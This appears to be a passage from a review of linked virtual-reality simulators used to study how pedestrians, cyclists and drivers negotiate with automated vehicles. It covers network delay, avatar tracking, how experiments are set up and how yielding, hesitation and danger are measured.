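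Xu built the Delft simulator in Unreal Engine, a commercial game engine with built-in support for multiplayer games. The server can be either a separate computer that nobody plays on (a dedicated server) or one participant's own computer (a listen server). Xu chose a listen server because it was easy to set up and the experiment had only two participants.

The participant on the host computer sees the AV brake slightly earlier than the other, because that computer holds the master copy and doesn't have to wait for messages about the AV. Xu considered fairness unimportant in a small experiment of this kind, but it probably matters when the experiment is about who goes first. Xu's design reduced the problem by having participants swap roles and starting positions while keeping the same computer, so the advantage did not always go to the pedestrian or to whoever stood nearer the AV.

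Rebling and colleagues divide the work differently. Each participant's computer calculates the movement of that person's own vehicle, while a central server handles the programmed traffic, the weather and collisions. If the server did everything, the delay between turning the wheel and feeling the tyres respond would be

delay = reading the input + trip to the server + physics + trip back + motor response

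Calculating the physics on the driver's own computer removes both trips.

Rebling and colleagues designed this arrangement so that laboratories in different cities could share one street. It should keep the steering wheel feeling right, but the pedestrian still sees the car late, by at least the time a message takes to arrive. They leave the detailed measurements to companion papers, so it is still unclear how well people can negotiate over such a distance. Azimi and Tavakoli built their platform for a local network and expect delays and loss of synchronisation to be the main difficulties in extending it.

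### What a delay does to a negotiation

If the network adds a delay of 100 milliseconds, the pedestrian sees a car travelling at 50 km/h about 1.4 metres behind its true position. At 15 km/h, the Delft AV's approach speed, the error is 0.4 metres. The table shows how far different road users travel during a delay.

| Road user | 50 ms | 100 ms | 250 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian at 1.5 m/s | 0.08 m | 0.15 m | 0.38 m |
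| Cyclist or slow AV at 15 km/h | 0.21 m | 0.42 m | 1.04 m |
| Car at 30 km/h | 0.42 m | 0.83 m | 2.08 m |
| Car at 50 km/h | 0.69 m | 1.39 m | 3.47 m |

At a steady speed, a delay of 100 milliseconds makes the time gap look 0.1 seconds longer, however fast the car is going. A pedestrian who accepts an apparent 3-second gap therefore has only 2.9 seconds. This hardly matters in a study that compares gaps of 3 and 7 seconds.

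The delay matters more when both people are reacting to each other. If each sees the other's movements 0.1 seconds late, a pedestrian who steps off the kerb sees the driver respond 0.2 seconds more slowly than they did. A car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time. The pedestrian may take the pause as a sign that the driver doesn't want to yield.

Two participants can disagree about who arrived first, because each computer shows its own user in the present and the other person slightly in the past. If a cyclist reaches the crossing point 0.05 seconds after a pedestrian and the delay is 0.1 seconds, each sees themselves getting there first. The server records only one order of arrival, which contradicts what one of them saw. Researchers who analyse very close encounters should therefore save what each participant's computer displayed as well as the server's record.

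Messages also arrive unevenly, which would make other road users appear to jerk along the street. Rebling and colleagues prevent this by moving each figure smoothly from one received position to the next. This usually adds a little delay, because the computer can't draw the movement towards a position until that position has arrived. A program could instead predict each position from the last known speed, but the prediction would be wrong whenever somebody braked or stepped back, which is when the other person most needs accurate information.

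### A real shuttle and a real cyclist

At the Technical University of Berlin, Kaiser, Groß and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*, linked a cyclist on a trainer with a real automated shuttle bus. The shuttle stood on a test bench, where electric motors resisted its wheels and another device resisted its steering, so it could accelerate, brake and steer while staying in place. A screen in front of its camera showed the virtual street from the shuttle's position.

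The cyclist also looked at a screen instead of wearing a headset. The bicycle stood on a platform that could tilt up to 7 degrees to either side, and sensors measured steering, lean, braking and pedalling. Trackers on the wrists followed the cyclist's hands.

The shuttle ran a simple program that made it follow the nearest person it detected. Raising a hand above the head started the program, and repeating the gesture stopped it. When the cyclist raised a hand, the trackers moved the arm of the cyclist's avatar, the figure that represents a person in the scene. The avatar appeared on the screen in front of the shuttle, the shuttle's software recognised the gesture in the camera image, and the wheels began to turn on the bench. The virtual shuttle then moved forward on the cyclist's screen.

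Kaiser and colleagues compared the bench with a proving ground, where the same shuttle followed a real cyclist around a course marked with cones. They tested three manoeuvres: a straight line with a stop, two and a quarter laps of a circle with a radius of 16.5 metres, and a double lane change. They ran each one twice in each place, for a total of 12 runs, and the cyclist aimed for about 4.5 km/h in every run.

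The shuttle took similar paths on the bench and the proving ground when the cyclist rode at similar speeds. When the cyclist went faster, it cut further inside the circle because it steered towards the cyclist's current position rather than following the cyclist's route. The straight-line test was set up incorrectly on the bench, so the cyclist covered a shorter distance than on the proving ground, and only the first part of each stretch was comparable. In the lane change, the shuttle's sideways position differed somewhat, probably because the cyclist paused for a different length of time between signalling and setting off.

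The experiment by Kaiser and colleagues shows that a real vehicle's camera, software and steering can respond sensibly to a live person in a virtual street, which earlier linked simulators did not attempt. At the German Aerospace Center, for example, the toolchain described in DLR's *VRU interaction* links simulators for different road users in digital copies of real places, but Kaiser and colleagues point out that its laboratory has no real vehicle in the loop. Their conclusion that the experiment proves the virtual set-up valid for realistic interaction studies is too strong. They compared plots of the paths by eye, with two runs per manoeuvre, at a speed slower than a brisk walk, and the cyclist and the shuttle never competed for the same space.

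The Berlin team also measured the delays between the cyclist's actions and the picture shown to the shuttle. They filmed both at 240 frames a second and repeated each test ten times.

| Cyclist's action | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Raising an arm | 89 ms |
| Lowering an arm | 188 ms |
| Front brake | 198 ms |
| Rear brake | 210 ms |
| Steering | 225 ms |
| Leaning | 243 ms |
| Pedalling, wheel already spinning | 1,345 ms |
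| Pedalling from a standstill | 1,492 ms |

Most of these delays are longer than the 100 milliseconds in the earlier example, even though the bench uses a local connection. The sensors, the small computer that collects their readings and the animation software all add time. At 15 km/h, a cyclist would travel almost a metre before the shuttle's camera could register the handlebars turning.

The pedalling delay seems to come from the commercial trainer. Kaiser and colleagues expect it to have a limited effect on the rider's immersion, because pedalling harder changes a bicycle's speed only gradually. That is reasonable for a cyclist who is already moving, but one setting off from a stop at a crossing would pedal for 1.5 seconds before the system registered any power, using up half of a 3-second gap. The brakes take effect in about 0.2 seconds. Because the system responds to braking so much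 faster than to pedalling, an experiment on this bench about who goes first would probably exaggerate how often cyclists yield. The Delft bicycle measures wheel speed instead of pedalling power, which may avoid the problem.

### How people appear to one another

Two people in the same virtual street also need to see each other. According to Xu, Kalantari and colleagues' linked simulators at Leeds showed the person as a simple geometric shape. An earlier Delft experiment with two pedestrians showed only their heads and shoulders.

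A simple shape can show a driver where a pedestrian is and how fast they're moving, but it shows little or nothing of where the pedestrian is looking. Lee and colleagues found that most of the pedestrians they observed looked towards the approaching vehicle, and a driver may well use that glance to judge whether someone is about to cross.

Xu gave participants lifelike virtual bodies. Pedestrians carried or wore six tracking devices, on the head, waist, hands and feet. The software calculated how their limbs were bent from the positions of the hands and feet, a method called inverse kinematics. For cyclists, it tracked only the head and hands and played a ready-made pedalling animation for the legs. Before the experiment, participants checked a copy of their virtual body in front of them and adjusted the trackers until it moved correctly. Cyclists also had to line up the real handlebars with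 the virtual ones, which were a slightly different size.

On a questionnaire about how strongly they felt present in the scene, participants in the new simulator gave it 4.3 for sensory fidelity, while participants in the earlier Delft experiment gave theirs 3.8. Scores for involvement and immersion were less than 0.2 higher in the new simulator. Xu attributes the improvement to the full bodies, the live tracking and the mix of road users. However, different people took part in the two experiments, so the comparison can't show how much the bodies contributed.

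The tracking was a weak point. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the pedestrian system 48 and the cyclist system 47. The average on this scale is 68 and anything up to 51 is a fail, though Xu describes the scores as adequate. When people are negotiating who goes first, poor tracking might be worse than showing them as simple shapes, because they could mistake a tracking error for a real movement. For example, a figure that leans forward while the real person is standing still looks like somebody about to cross.

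The headsets also record where each person is looking, and the simulator can use this to make their avatar look the same way. This could let researchers record eye contact, which Lee and colleagues had to leave out of their roadside study. Xu analysed only how long pedestrians looked at the AV, and left glances between the two participants for future work. Pedestrians looked at the AV for less time when they were with someone else.

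### How many people can take part

Azimi and Tavakoli's survey of linked simulators covers 13 studies, of which ten link two road users and the other three link three. Six of the ten pair a driver with a pedestrian, three pair two pedestrians, and one pairs an AV with a pedestrian. An early study joined a full driving cabin to a CAVE, and another gave the pedestrian augmented-reality glasses, which add virtual objects to the wearer's view of the real world.

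*MAD-IVE* (2023) is the only entry that includes a cyclist. This low-cost system links a driver at a desktop simulator with a pedestrian and a cyclist, both wearing headsets. The other two studies with three road users combine an AV, a driver and a pedestrian. Software may be driving the AV, so these studies do not necessarily have three live participants.

The survey probably undercounts cyclists. It lists a 2022 simulator by Lindner and colleagues as having a pedestrian, although their paper's title is about bicycles and automated vehicles. Rebling and colleagues repeat the entry in their own comparison. The survey also lists a 2018 project by Kearney and colleagues as having a driver and a pedestrian, although its title mentions cars, bicyclists and pedestrians. Even so, live cyclists are clearly rare. Rebling and colleagues compared eight frameworks based on CARLA and found documented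 support for a live cyclist only in their own.

Newer platforms let more people take part at once. *TransCAVE-E* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tongji University in Shanghai that connects headsets, a driving cockpit and a CAVE to a server on its own local network.

| Platform | Live people at once | Live roles | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delft | 2 | pedestrian, cyclist | one participant's computer is the server |
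| Villanova | 3 with the listed equipment | driver, cyclist, and pedestrian or bus passenger | one computer each on a local network |
| TransCAVE-E | up to 4 | pedestrian, driver | server on a dedicated local network |
| CARLAverse | no fixed number | driver, cyclist, pedestrian | central server, with own vehicle calculated locally |
| Berlin test bench | 1, plus a real shuttle | cyclist | shared scene on a local network |

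Rebling and colleagues credit the Villanova platform with four live road users, including a public transport passenger. But Azimi and Tavakoli's equipment list has three headsets and one treadmill, which the pedestrian and the passenger share, so those two could not take part together without more equipment. Ye and colleagues warn that synchronisation may become a bottleneck beyond four people. Their two demonstration experiments each had a live pedestrian or a live driver facing an AV, so neither tested negotiation between several people.

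More unusually, TransCAVE-E uses a separate program to control the AV's external signals. The server sends the program the positions of the pedestrian and the AV, and the program decides whether to switch the signal on and returns its decision. Researchers can replace the program without rebuilding the virtual street. In the pedestrian experiment, the program updated its assessment ten times a second, so a decision could rest on information up to 0.1 seconds old, not counting network delay.

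### Why there are not more of these studies

The nineteen people who answered Bazilinskyy and colleagues' questionnaire did not see a lack of interest, their own or the field's, as an obstacle, but about three quarters said that the complexity of designing, running and analysing such studies was a barrier. Asked what they would need, eight mentioned suitable technology and hardware, and four mentioned expertise in methods and a strong theoretical basis. The questionnaire went to people at one conference, some of whom had already signed up for a workshop on the subject, so it probably overstates the field's enthusiasm.

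Equipment is expensive, and commercial simulators often run on closed software that researchers can't easily adapt. Azimi and Tavakoli published their code and a full parts list to help, but they acknowledge that the headsets, treadmill and moving seat may still be too expensive or too large for some institutions. The workshop group on virtual reality wanted systems that also accept a keyboard, mouse or touchscreen. That would let more laboratories take part, although someone pressing a key to cross the road gives the other person far less movement to interpret.

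The same group disagreed about whether participants should be aware of each other outside the simulation. At Delft, each pair prepared for the experiment together and then walked or cycled in the same room. People who have just met may be more polite than strangers at a kerb, and each knows that the other figure is a person and not a program. Separate rooms would make the encounter more anonymous and prevent participants from bumping into each other.

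## How is a conflict set up so that it can be repeated?

Two people who move freely around a virtual street will rarely reach a crossing together. A pedestrian who is 4.5 metres from the point where the paths meet and walks at 1.5 m/s gets there in 3 seconds. A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) must then be 40 metres away to arrive at the same time. If the pedestrian walks at 1.2 m/s instead, the walk takes 3.75 seconds, and the car is already 10 metres past the meeting point when the pedestrian arrives.

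Experimenters usually control the encounter up to a certain moment and let people move freely after it, because fixing both road users' movements in advance would leave them nothing to negotiate.

### Releasing people at the right moment

In Leeds, Kalantari and colleagues had the driver go round an 890-metre stretch of road with two zebra crossings and two unmarked ones. The two ends of the road looked identical, so it worked as an endless loop. The pedestrian stood on a floor marker where a bus stop blocked the view of the nearest lane. When the car was 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 seconds from the crossing, the computer played a tone that only the pedestrian could hear. The pedestrian then stepped up to the kerb, looked at the traffic and crossed if it felt safe. Once the car had passed, the scene faded to grey and the pedestrian went back to the marker.

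At 30 mph, those gaps put the car between 40 and 94 metres away when the tone sounded. The method fixes the time gap, so the distance varies with the driver's speed. Drivers averaged 13.5 m/s between encounters, with a standard deviation of 1.7 m/s, so a 3-second gap usually put the car between 35 and 46 metres away. Kalantari and colleagues suggest that future studies control the distance as well.

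The pedestrian needed roughly a second to reach the kerb, so a 3-second gap had shrunk to about 2 seconds by the time they could judge it. Each lane was 4.5 metres wide and took about 3 seconds to cross at a normal pace, so at the shortest gap the pedestrian could safely go first only if the driver slowed down. A driver who noticed the pedestrian one second after the tone would have to brake firmly, at about 3.4 m/s², to stop at the crossing. With a 7-second gap, 1.1 m/s² would be enough.

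The driver couldn't hear the tone, so had no reason to slow down before seeing the pedestrian. But the pedestrian knew that a car was coming every time the tone sounded and only had to find out how close it was. The bus stop also hid the pedestrian's approach to the kerb. Kalantari and colleagues acknowledge that on real streets people who can see each other already interact during the approach, so their experiment doesn't capture drivers slowing down for somebody still walking towards the road.

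In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had two live drivers merge from separate lanes into one. Each driver saw the simple track from above on a monitor. The cars started in a tunnel, where the drivers could watch both cars approach but could not control them. Both drivers gained control at the same instant, once both cars had left the tunnel.

Siebinga and colleagues chose the starting positions by projected headway, the distance between the two front bumpers at the merge point if neither driver changed speed. The cars were 4.5 metres long, so any smaller headway meant a collision unless a driver reacted. Nine pairs of drivers faced 11 combinations of headway and speed difference, ten times each.

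When neither driver had an advantage, each went first in about half the trials. In five of the other ten combinations, the same car went first in every trial, whoever was driving. In one of these, a car had a 4-metre lead at equal speed, which is less than half a second of travel. So even when the cars would collide if nobody reacted, there can be almost nothing to negotiate. To study negotiation, an experimenter has to set up conflicts in which neither driver has more than a slight advantage.

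Other studies place people at chosen spots and start the trial from there. In the Delft experiment, a button on the hand controller started each trial. Xu had two participants stand side by side, 3 metres apart, so that the approaching AV was about 0.7 seconds closer to one than to the other. Participants also crossed alone from the same two spots, so Xu can compare the same person in the same place with and without the other participant.

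The computer can also use the participant's position as a trigger. It tracks the headset, so it could release a car when the person's head crosses an invisible line, which would give fast and slow walkers the same time gap. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, used position to control how the cars behaved. Their pedestrians walked on an omnidirectional treadmill towards a street full of AVs, which kept to 15.6 m/s (35 mph) while the pedestrian was on the pavement. In two of the three driving styles, the AVs slowed down when the pedestrian entered a waiting area by the road. But participants can discover the trigger and use it, as they can with any reactive rule.

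### Reasons to hurry

People who lose nothing by waiting will often wait, so Kalantari and colleagues asked both the driver and the pedestrian to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but still wanted to stay safe. They also reminded both that pedestrians have the right-of-way at a zebra crossing. Each participant received £20 whatever happened, so their only reason to hurry was imaginary.

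Siebinga and colleagues built penalties for delay and collision into the experiment. The further a driver strayed from the starting speed, the more strongly the steering wheel vibrated. After a collision, both drivers had to wait 20 seconds, a little longer than a whole trial. The researchers told drivers that the experiment was neither a game nor a race, and that nobody had the right-of-way.

The experimenter chooses the size of such a penalty, and that choice partly determines how boldly participants act. In the earlier game of chicken, the penalty for a crash was 1,000 seconds and each side went about 0.5% of the time. If the penalty were only 20 seconds and the other losses stayed the same, each side would go 23% of the time. Real drivers, however, can watch each other and adjust, and Siebinga and colleagues' participants collided in only 28 of 990 trials.

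Instructions can also reveal what the vehicle will do, and this happens outside virtual reality too. In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), 32 people crossed a road in a staged car-park scene, apparently in front of a real car. The experimenters told them beforehand that the car would stop before a line marked by pylons, then set off again or wait depending on whether a pedestrian was there. This is useful for studying how people understand a stationary car, but participants no longer had to judge whether it would stop.

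Some researchers hide the purpose of the experiment instead. Jayaraman and colleagues asked people to carry three numbered balls across the street, one at a time, and put them in matching boxes. Each participant crossed six times per condition without being told to cross. Tran and Parker (2024), in *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, reviewed two of their own experiments and recommended such disguised tasks, along with rewards for safe crossings and penalties for risky ones. A few of their participants had said they were more careful because they knew they were in a study, while others took more risks because nothing could hurt them. A disguised task should reduce the extra caution, but probably not the feeling of safety.

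### Two ways for an AV to slow down

When the other road user is an AV, the experimenter also has to decide how the AV approaches. The Delft AV and the one that Ye and colleagues used on the TransCAVE-E platform both started about 30 metres away and began to brake at 15 metres, but they behaved very differently after that. The times in the table are calculated from the published speeds and distances.

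| | Delft | TransCAVE-E, yielding |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 m away at 15 km/h (4.2 m/s) | 32 m away at 7 m/s |
| Steady approach | 3.6 s | 2.4 s |
| Braking | 2.5 m/s² for 1.1 s, over 3.1 m | about 2 m/s² for 3.6 s, over 12.5 m |
| Creeping at 5 km/h | 6.4 s, over 8.9 m | none |
| Final position | 3 m from the person | 2.5 m before the conflict point |
| Total time to stop | 11.1 s | 6.0 s |

The Delft car brakes for only about a second. A pedestrian who looks away during that second then sees a car moving at walking pace, with nothing in its motion to show whether it will stop. The car is also hardly a threat by then, because braking has raised the time it would take to reach the pedestrian at its current speed from 3.6 to 8.6 seconds.

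The street was about 5 metres wide, which takes around 4 seconds to cross. During the first 4.6 seconds of the car's creep, a pedestrian could therefore cross safely even if the car never stopped. Someone could set off then without understanding that the car was yielding or trusting it to do so. If the car started moving when the participant pressed the button, the average lone pedestrian set off during this creep.

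The yielding car in TransCAVE-E starts to brake 2.1 seconds from the conflict point. Until then it travels at 7 m/s, the same constant speed as the car that doesn't yield. Half a second after braking starts, it has slowed to about 6 m/s and is only 25 centimetres behind where the other car would be. After one second it is 9 metres from the conflict point and moving at 5 m/s. If it stopped braking then, it would arrive in 1.8 seconds, so anyone who steps out at that moment is relying on it to keep braking.

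This makes the TransCAVE-E approach a better test of whether people can interpret an AV's motion and are willing to act on it. The Delft approach mostly shows how long people hesitate before crossing in front of a car that has already become easy to avoid. People also set off earlier when a car travelling at the same speed braked sooner and stopped farther away, according to the human data that *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* uses for comparison. Xu chose early braking for this reason. However, *Gentlemen on the Road* (2020), a study of Korean pedestrians' head movements, suggests that an AV's intention becomes more confusing the more slowly it yields. Both findings can hold if people benefit from seeing the car brake early but are confused when it takes a long time to finish braking, as the Delft car does.

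External signals complicate the timing. Xu's AV had a light on top that turned green when the car had detected somebody and would give way, and Xu explained the light to participants beforehand. A pedestrian who set off early may have been responding to the light, the braking or both. In one of Ye and colleagues' conditions, the signal came on when the AV was 25 metres away, 1.4 seconds before the yielding car began to brake. Anyone who stepped out during those 1.4 seconds did so before the car's motion changed, which makes the signal's influence easier to isolate.

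A simulated car's published settings do not always match its reported behaviour. Jayaraman and colleagues' three driving styles began to react to the pedestrian at 50, 30 and 10 metres, with maximum accelerations of 3, 5 and 8 m/s² respectively. At 15.6 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 15 metres to stop, so the third, aggressive style could not stop in 10. Yet they report that the cars always stopped for somebody in the road, so the simulated car presumably braked harder than the published maximum.

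In one of Tran and Parker's experiments, AVs travelling at 50 km/h reportedly braked at 3.5 m/s² from 50 metres away and stopped 3 metres from the participant. Braking at that rate would have stopped them more than 20 metres away, and stopping at 3 metres would have required only about 2 m/s². Another laboratory repeating the experiment would have to guess which figure is right, and the choice would change how obviously the car appeared to be yielding.

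### Cars that always stop

The Delft AV gave way in every trial, which is less common than having the car yield in only some trials. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) covers 31 experiments published between 2010 and 2020. The car sometimes yielded and sometimes drove on in 22 of them, always yielded in five and never yielded in two.

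Some experiments used a car that always yielded, either because the law required it to stop or because its external signal could only show that crossing was safe. But Tran and colleagues pass on a warning from one of the studies that participants may come to expect the car to stop, and so step straight into the road.

A study in which the AV always yields cannot reveal misplaced trust, which means relying on a car to stop when it will not. For example, one pedestrian watches for braking, and another walks out as soon as an AV appears. If the AV yields all ten times, both cross safely every time. The careless pedestrian is also faster, so the results may make this person look more confident and the encounters more efficient. If three of the ten cars drive on, the careless pedestrian steps in front of all three.

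An experiment in which every AV yields can therefore show how quickly people accept an offer to cross, but not whether they would notice that there was no offer. This limits what the Delft study can show about trust. Xu never told participants that the AV would always give way, but they could have worked it out because it did so in all ten crossings.

Jayaraman and colleagues did not tell participants that the AVs would always stop for someone in the road. During training, participants stood behind a fence and watched AVs drive past at full speed without reacting to them, which may have made them less inclined to trust the cars blindly. But the cars stopped for everyone who entered their lane, so the experiment could not show whether people would wrongly trust a car that fails to stop.

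Meeting many cars that do not yield may teach participants to be more cautious than they would be on the street. Half of Ye and colleagues' conditions had a non-yielding AV, which is probably a much higher proportion than pedestrians would meet at a busy zebra crossing. When AVs drove on in Tran and Parker's experiments, some participants concluded that the car had not recognised them or was malfunctioning. A non-yielding car used to test trust can therefore also lower it for the rest of the session.

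Participants can learn the wrong thing from repeated trials. In Tran and Parker's experiment with traffic in two lanes, an AV was programmed to yield 13 seconds into each trial, whatever the participant did. Six of the 32 participants moved towards the road or otherwise tested the car to see what would make it stop. One concluded that it had stopped because they got close to the lane and took a couple of steps forward. Stepping forward at about 13 seconds would seem to confirm that the car reacts to pedestrians.

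Random order spreads participants' learning across the conditions. Kalantari and colleagues gave each pair ten practice encounters, then 40 in random order, four for each combination of time gap and crossing type. Jayaraman and colleagues used a balanced Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition comes directly before and after every other condition equally often. This evens out the effect of one kind of driving on how people react to the next.

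With either method, the fortieth encounter can still differ from the first, because a driver and a pedestrian who meet 40 times can develop habits, such as one of them usually giving way. Siebinga and colleagues randomly mirrored each driver's view so that the driver seemed to approach from the left in some trials and from the right in others. This stops drivers from adopting a rule such as "the car on the left goes first", though one person in a pair could still get into the habit of giving way.

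At Delft, all participants crossed alone before crossing with another person. By the first shared crossing, each had seen the AV yield four times, twice on foot and twice on the bicycle. If people hesitated less when crossing with someone else, some of the difference could be due to practice. Xu could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of company by having half the pairs start with the shared crossings.

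### What else is in the street

At a zebra crossing, a pedestrian may go because the law gives them priority rather than because they have read the car's movement correctly. Tran and colleagues note that some researchers in Germany and the Netherlands, where drivers must yield at these crossings, chose unmarked roads so that participants would stay cautious. However, an AV that yields on an unmarked road does more than the law requires, which participants may find odd.

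Kalantari and colleagues tested both, so they could measure the effect of priority directly. The pedestrian always went first at the zebra when the gap was 5 seconds or more, so three of the five zebra conditions add little evidence about who goes first. Gaps between 2 and 4 seconds would probably have been more informative there. Xu used a shared space, a street without marked lanes, crossings or priority signs, where nobody had a clear right-of-way. The results therefore do not transfer directly to a zebra or an ordinary side street.

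Traffic in the far lane makes a scene more realistic but makes the results harder to explain, because a pedestrian who waits may be reacting to the AV, the other car or the effort of watching both. Ye and colleagues included an oncoming car in every condition, so it cannot account for a difference between conditions, but it may have made people slower in all of them.

Tran and Parker instead varied whether an AV, a human-driven car or nothing stopped in the far lane when the AV in the near lane yielded. If nothing stops in the far lane, a pedestrian who crosses in front of the yielding AV may step into the path of another car, a danger that an experiment with one vehicle cannot reproduce. Only two of the 31 experiments in the review required participants to deal with more than one vehicle while crossing.

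Extra people in a scene can be background or part of the conflict. Tran and Parker put eight animated figures on the pavement of their two-lane street, some chatting and others exercising. Participants liked the company, but the figures were not trying to cross, so they could not affect who went first. In the other experiment, two live pedestrians stood 10 metres apart, and the AV might stop for either of them or for neither. Each had to work out whom the car was stopping for, and its decisions confused 15 of the 25 participants.

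Two live participants do not always have to settle with each other who goes first. In the Delft study, the pedestrian and the cyclist crossed the same street side by side on roughly parallel paths, so each had a conflict with the automated vehicle but not with the other.

The side-street corner would be harder to set up than any of these scenes, because the AV meets the cyclist and then the pedestrian. Suppose the experimenter times the AV to reach the cyclist's path at the same moment as the cyclist, and the AV would otherwise reach the pedestrian 3 seconds after the pedestrian arrives at the kerb. If the cyclist brakes and lets the AV turn, the pedestrian faces a gap of about 3 seconds. If the AV waits 2 seconds for the cyclist, the gap grows to about 5 seconds, plus any time the AV loses picking up speed again.

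The experimenter can control the start of the first conflict, but its outcome sets the conditions for the next. Scripting the cyclist would restore control over the pedestrian's time gap but remove one of the two negotiations. Otherwise, the experimenter has to record the gap each pedestrian faced and run enough trials to compare those with similar gaps.

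## How are yielding, hesitation and danger measured?

Every virtual reality trial records everyone's position over time, about 40 times a second at Delft and 50 times a second in Colley and colleagues' experiment. Researchers calculate yielding, hesitation and danger from these records, and the results depend on which moments they measure between.

At a hypothetical crossing with no zebra markings, a pedestrian stands behind a bus stop beside a lane 3.6 metres wide while an automated vehicle approaches at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

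| Time | Pedestrian | AV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | presses a button to start the trial | 70 m from the crossing |
| 2 s | hears a tone and heads for the kerb | 50 m away |
| 3 s | looks at the AV for the first time | 40 m away |
| 3.5 s | stops at the kerb | 35 m away |
| 4 s | waits | 30 m away, starts braking at 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 s | steps off and walks at 1.2 m/s | 21.25 m away, down to 7.5 m/s |
| 6 s | is a third of the way across | 15 m away, stops braking and rolls on at 5 m/s |
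| 8 s | leaves the lane | 5 m away |
| 9 s | is on the far side | reaches the crossing |

To keep the calculations simple, the pedestrian is treated as a point and the conflict area (the patch of road that both road users need) as the full width of the lane.

### Who went first, and what it cost

Kalantari and colleagues counted the pedestrian as going first if they stepped off the kerb after the tone, before the car reached the crossing, and kept walking to the other side. A pedestrian who stepped out and then stepped back did not count as going first, even if the driver had already braked.

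Recording who went first is easy, but it doesn't distinguish a courteous yield from a near miss. The Leeds study had no collisions, but drivers had to brake harshly or swerve in just under 1% of encounters. If the pedestrian kept walking, those encounters are counted the same as any other in which the pedestrian went first.

Vehicle delay adds the driver's side of the story:

vehicle delay = actual time from tone to crossing − (distance at tone ÷ speed at tone)

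The AV took 7 seconds and would have needed 50 ÷ 10 = 5 seconds at constant speed, so its delay was 2 seconds. A driver who speeds up to get through first has a negative delay. The formula leaves out time lost after the crossing, which is roughly another 0.6 seconds if the AV accelerates back to 10 m/s at 2 m/s². If the AV follows a fixed script, the experimenter chose its delay, so delay measures yielding only when a live driver or a reactive program controls the car.

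### When does hesitation begin?

Crossing initiation time is the delay between a cue and the first step into the road, but laboratories use different cues. The TransCAVE-E definitions come from *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which first reported the pedestrian experiment that Ye and colleagues later used to demonstrate their platform.

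| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Invented crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds: crossing initiation time | tone | pedestrian steps off the kerb | 3 s |
| Delft: negotiation time | button press | last change of pace before entering the AV's path | 5 s |
| TransCAVE-E: crossing initiation time | first look at the vehicle | pedestrian starts to cross without stopping again | 2 s |
| TransCAVE-E: hesitation time | first look at the vehicle | same, counting only the time spent pausing | 1.5 s |

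One pedestrian's hesitation could therefore be measured as anything from 1.5 to 5 seconds. Published averages are also hard to compare. Xu's model, from Delft, gives 8.2 seconds of negotiation for a lone pedestrian starting on the side farther from the AV. In Shanghai, Sun and colleagues report a crossing initiation time of 6.9 seconds and a hesitation time of 5.6 seconds when a yielding AV showed no signal. These figures don't show that people in Delft were more hesitant, because Xu's timing had already started when the AV was 30 metres away, perhaps before the pedestrian had looked at it. The Delft car also took nearly twice as long to stop.

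The end of the hesitation is also hard to determine. Xu's shared space had no kerb, so Xu used the pedestrian's speed to identify when the crossing began. After smoothing the speed record, Xu marked each point where the person sped up, slowed down or reached a minimum, and took the last such point before they entered the area in front of the AV as the start of the crossing. This method records a later start, and so a longer negotiation, for someone who sets off confidently, slows slightly on the way and then continues than for someone who waits and then walks steadily.

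Sun and colleagues count a pedestrian as pausing when their speed is below 0.5 m/s and falling. Taken literally, this excludes someone standing still, whose speed is no longer falling, so the table above assumes that standing still counts. Their participants moved with a hand-held controller instead of walking, so they paused by easing off a control, which takes less effort than stopping mid-stride. The paper gives two average hesitation times for its adaptive signal, 3.45 and 2.63 seconds, without explaining the difference.

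### How close did they come?

Time to collision (TTC) is the time left until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present speed and direction. For a car heading towards somebody in its path,

TTC = distance to the person ÷ speed of the car

When the pedestrian steps off at 5 seconds, the TTC is 21.25 ÷ 7.5, or about 2.8 seconds. The pedestrian needs 3 seconds to clear the lane, so the two are narrowly on a collision course. At 6 seconds the AV is 3 seconds away and the pedestrian needs only 2 more, so they are no longer on a collision course. There is then no TTC to calculate, as was the case while the pedestrian stood at the kerb. *HERMES* (2026), which predicts conflicts at junctions, points out that road users in cities often violate the assumption of constant speed by turning, yielding and braking.

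Post-encroachment time (PET) needs no such assumption:

PET = time the second road user enters the conflict area − time the first one leaves it

In this example, PET is 9 − 8 = 1 second. Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, estimated PET by dividing the vehicle's distance by its speed at the moment the pedestrian left its path. That also gives 1 second (5 ÷ 5), because the AV in the example kept a steady speed. If it had then braked to a halt, the true PET would have been much longer, but the estimate would still have been 1 second.

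The third measure is the difference in arrival times, which Sun and colleagues call the time difference to collision:

arrival difference = | pedestrian's distance ÷ pedestrian's speed − vehicle's distance ÷ vehicle's speed |

Both distances run to the point where the paths cross, here the middle of the lane. When the pedestrian steps off, the difference is |1.5 − 2.8|, or 1.3 seconds. One second later it is |0.5 − 3|, or 2.5 seconds. The definition doesn't specify when to measure, so a study that reports this measure needs to state the moment it used. The vertical bars also remove the sign, so stepping out one second ahead of a car and one second behind it both score 1, although the first is frightening and the second is routine. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) describes a refined version that includes a minimum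 safe time and suits crossings where something blocks the pedestrian's view.

Whether the invented crossing was dangerous depends on the measure. It was a traffic conflict in the traditional sense, because an AV that never braked would have arrived at 7 seconds, when the pedestrian was 2.4 metres into the lane. But *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) gives 1.5 seconds as a common danger threshold for TTC, and the crossing's 2.8 seconds is well above that, so it would not count as dangerous. The paper also cites a PET threshold of up to 6 seconds, and the crossing is far below that, so it would count as dangerous. A threshold that high would also include a large share of ordinary crossings in front of a moving car.

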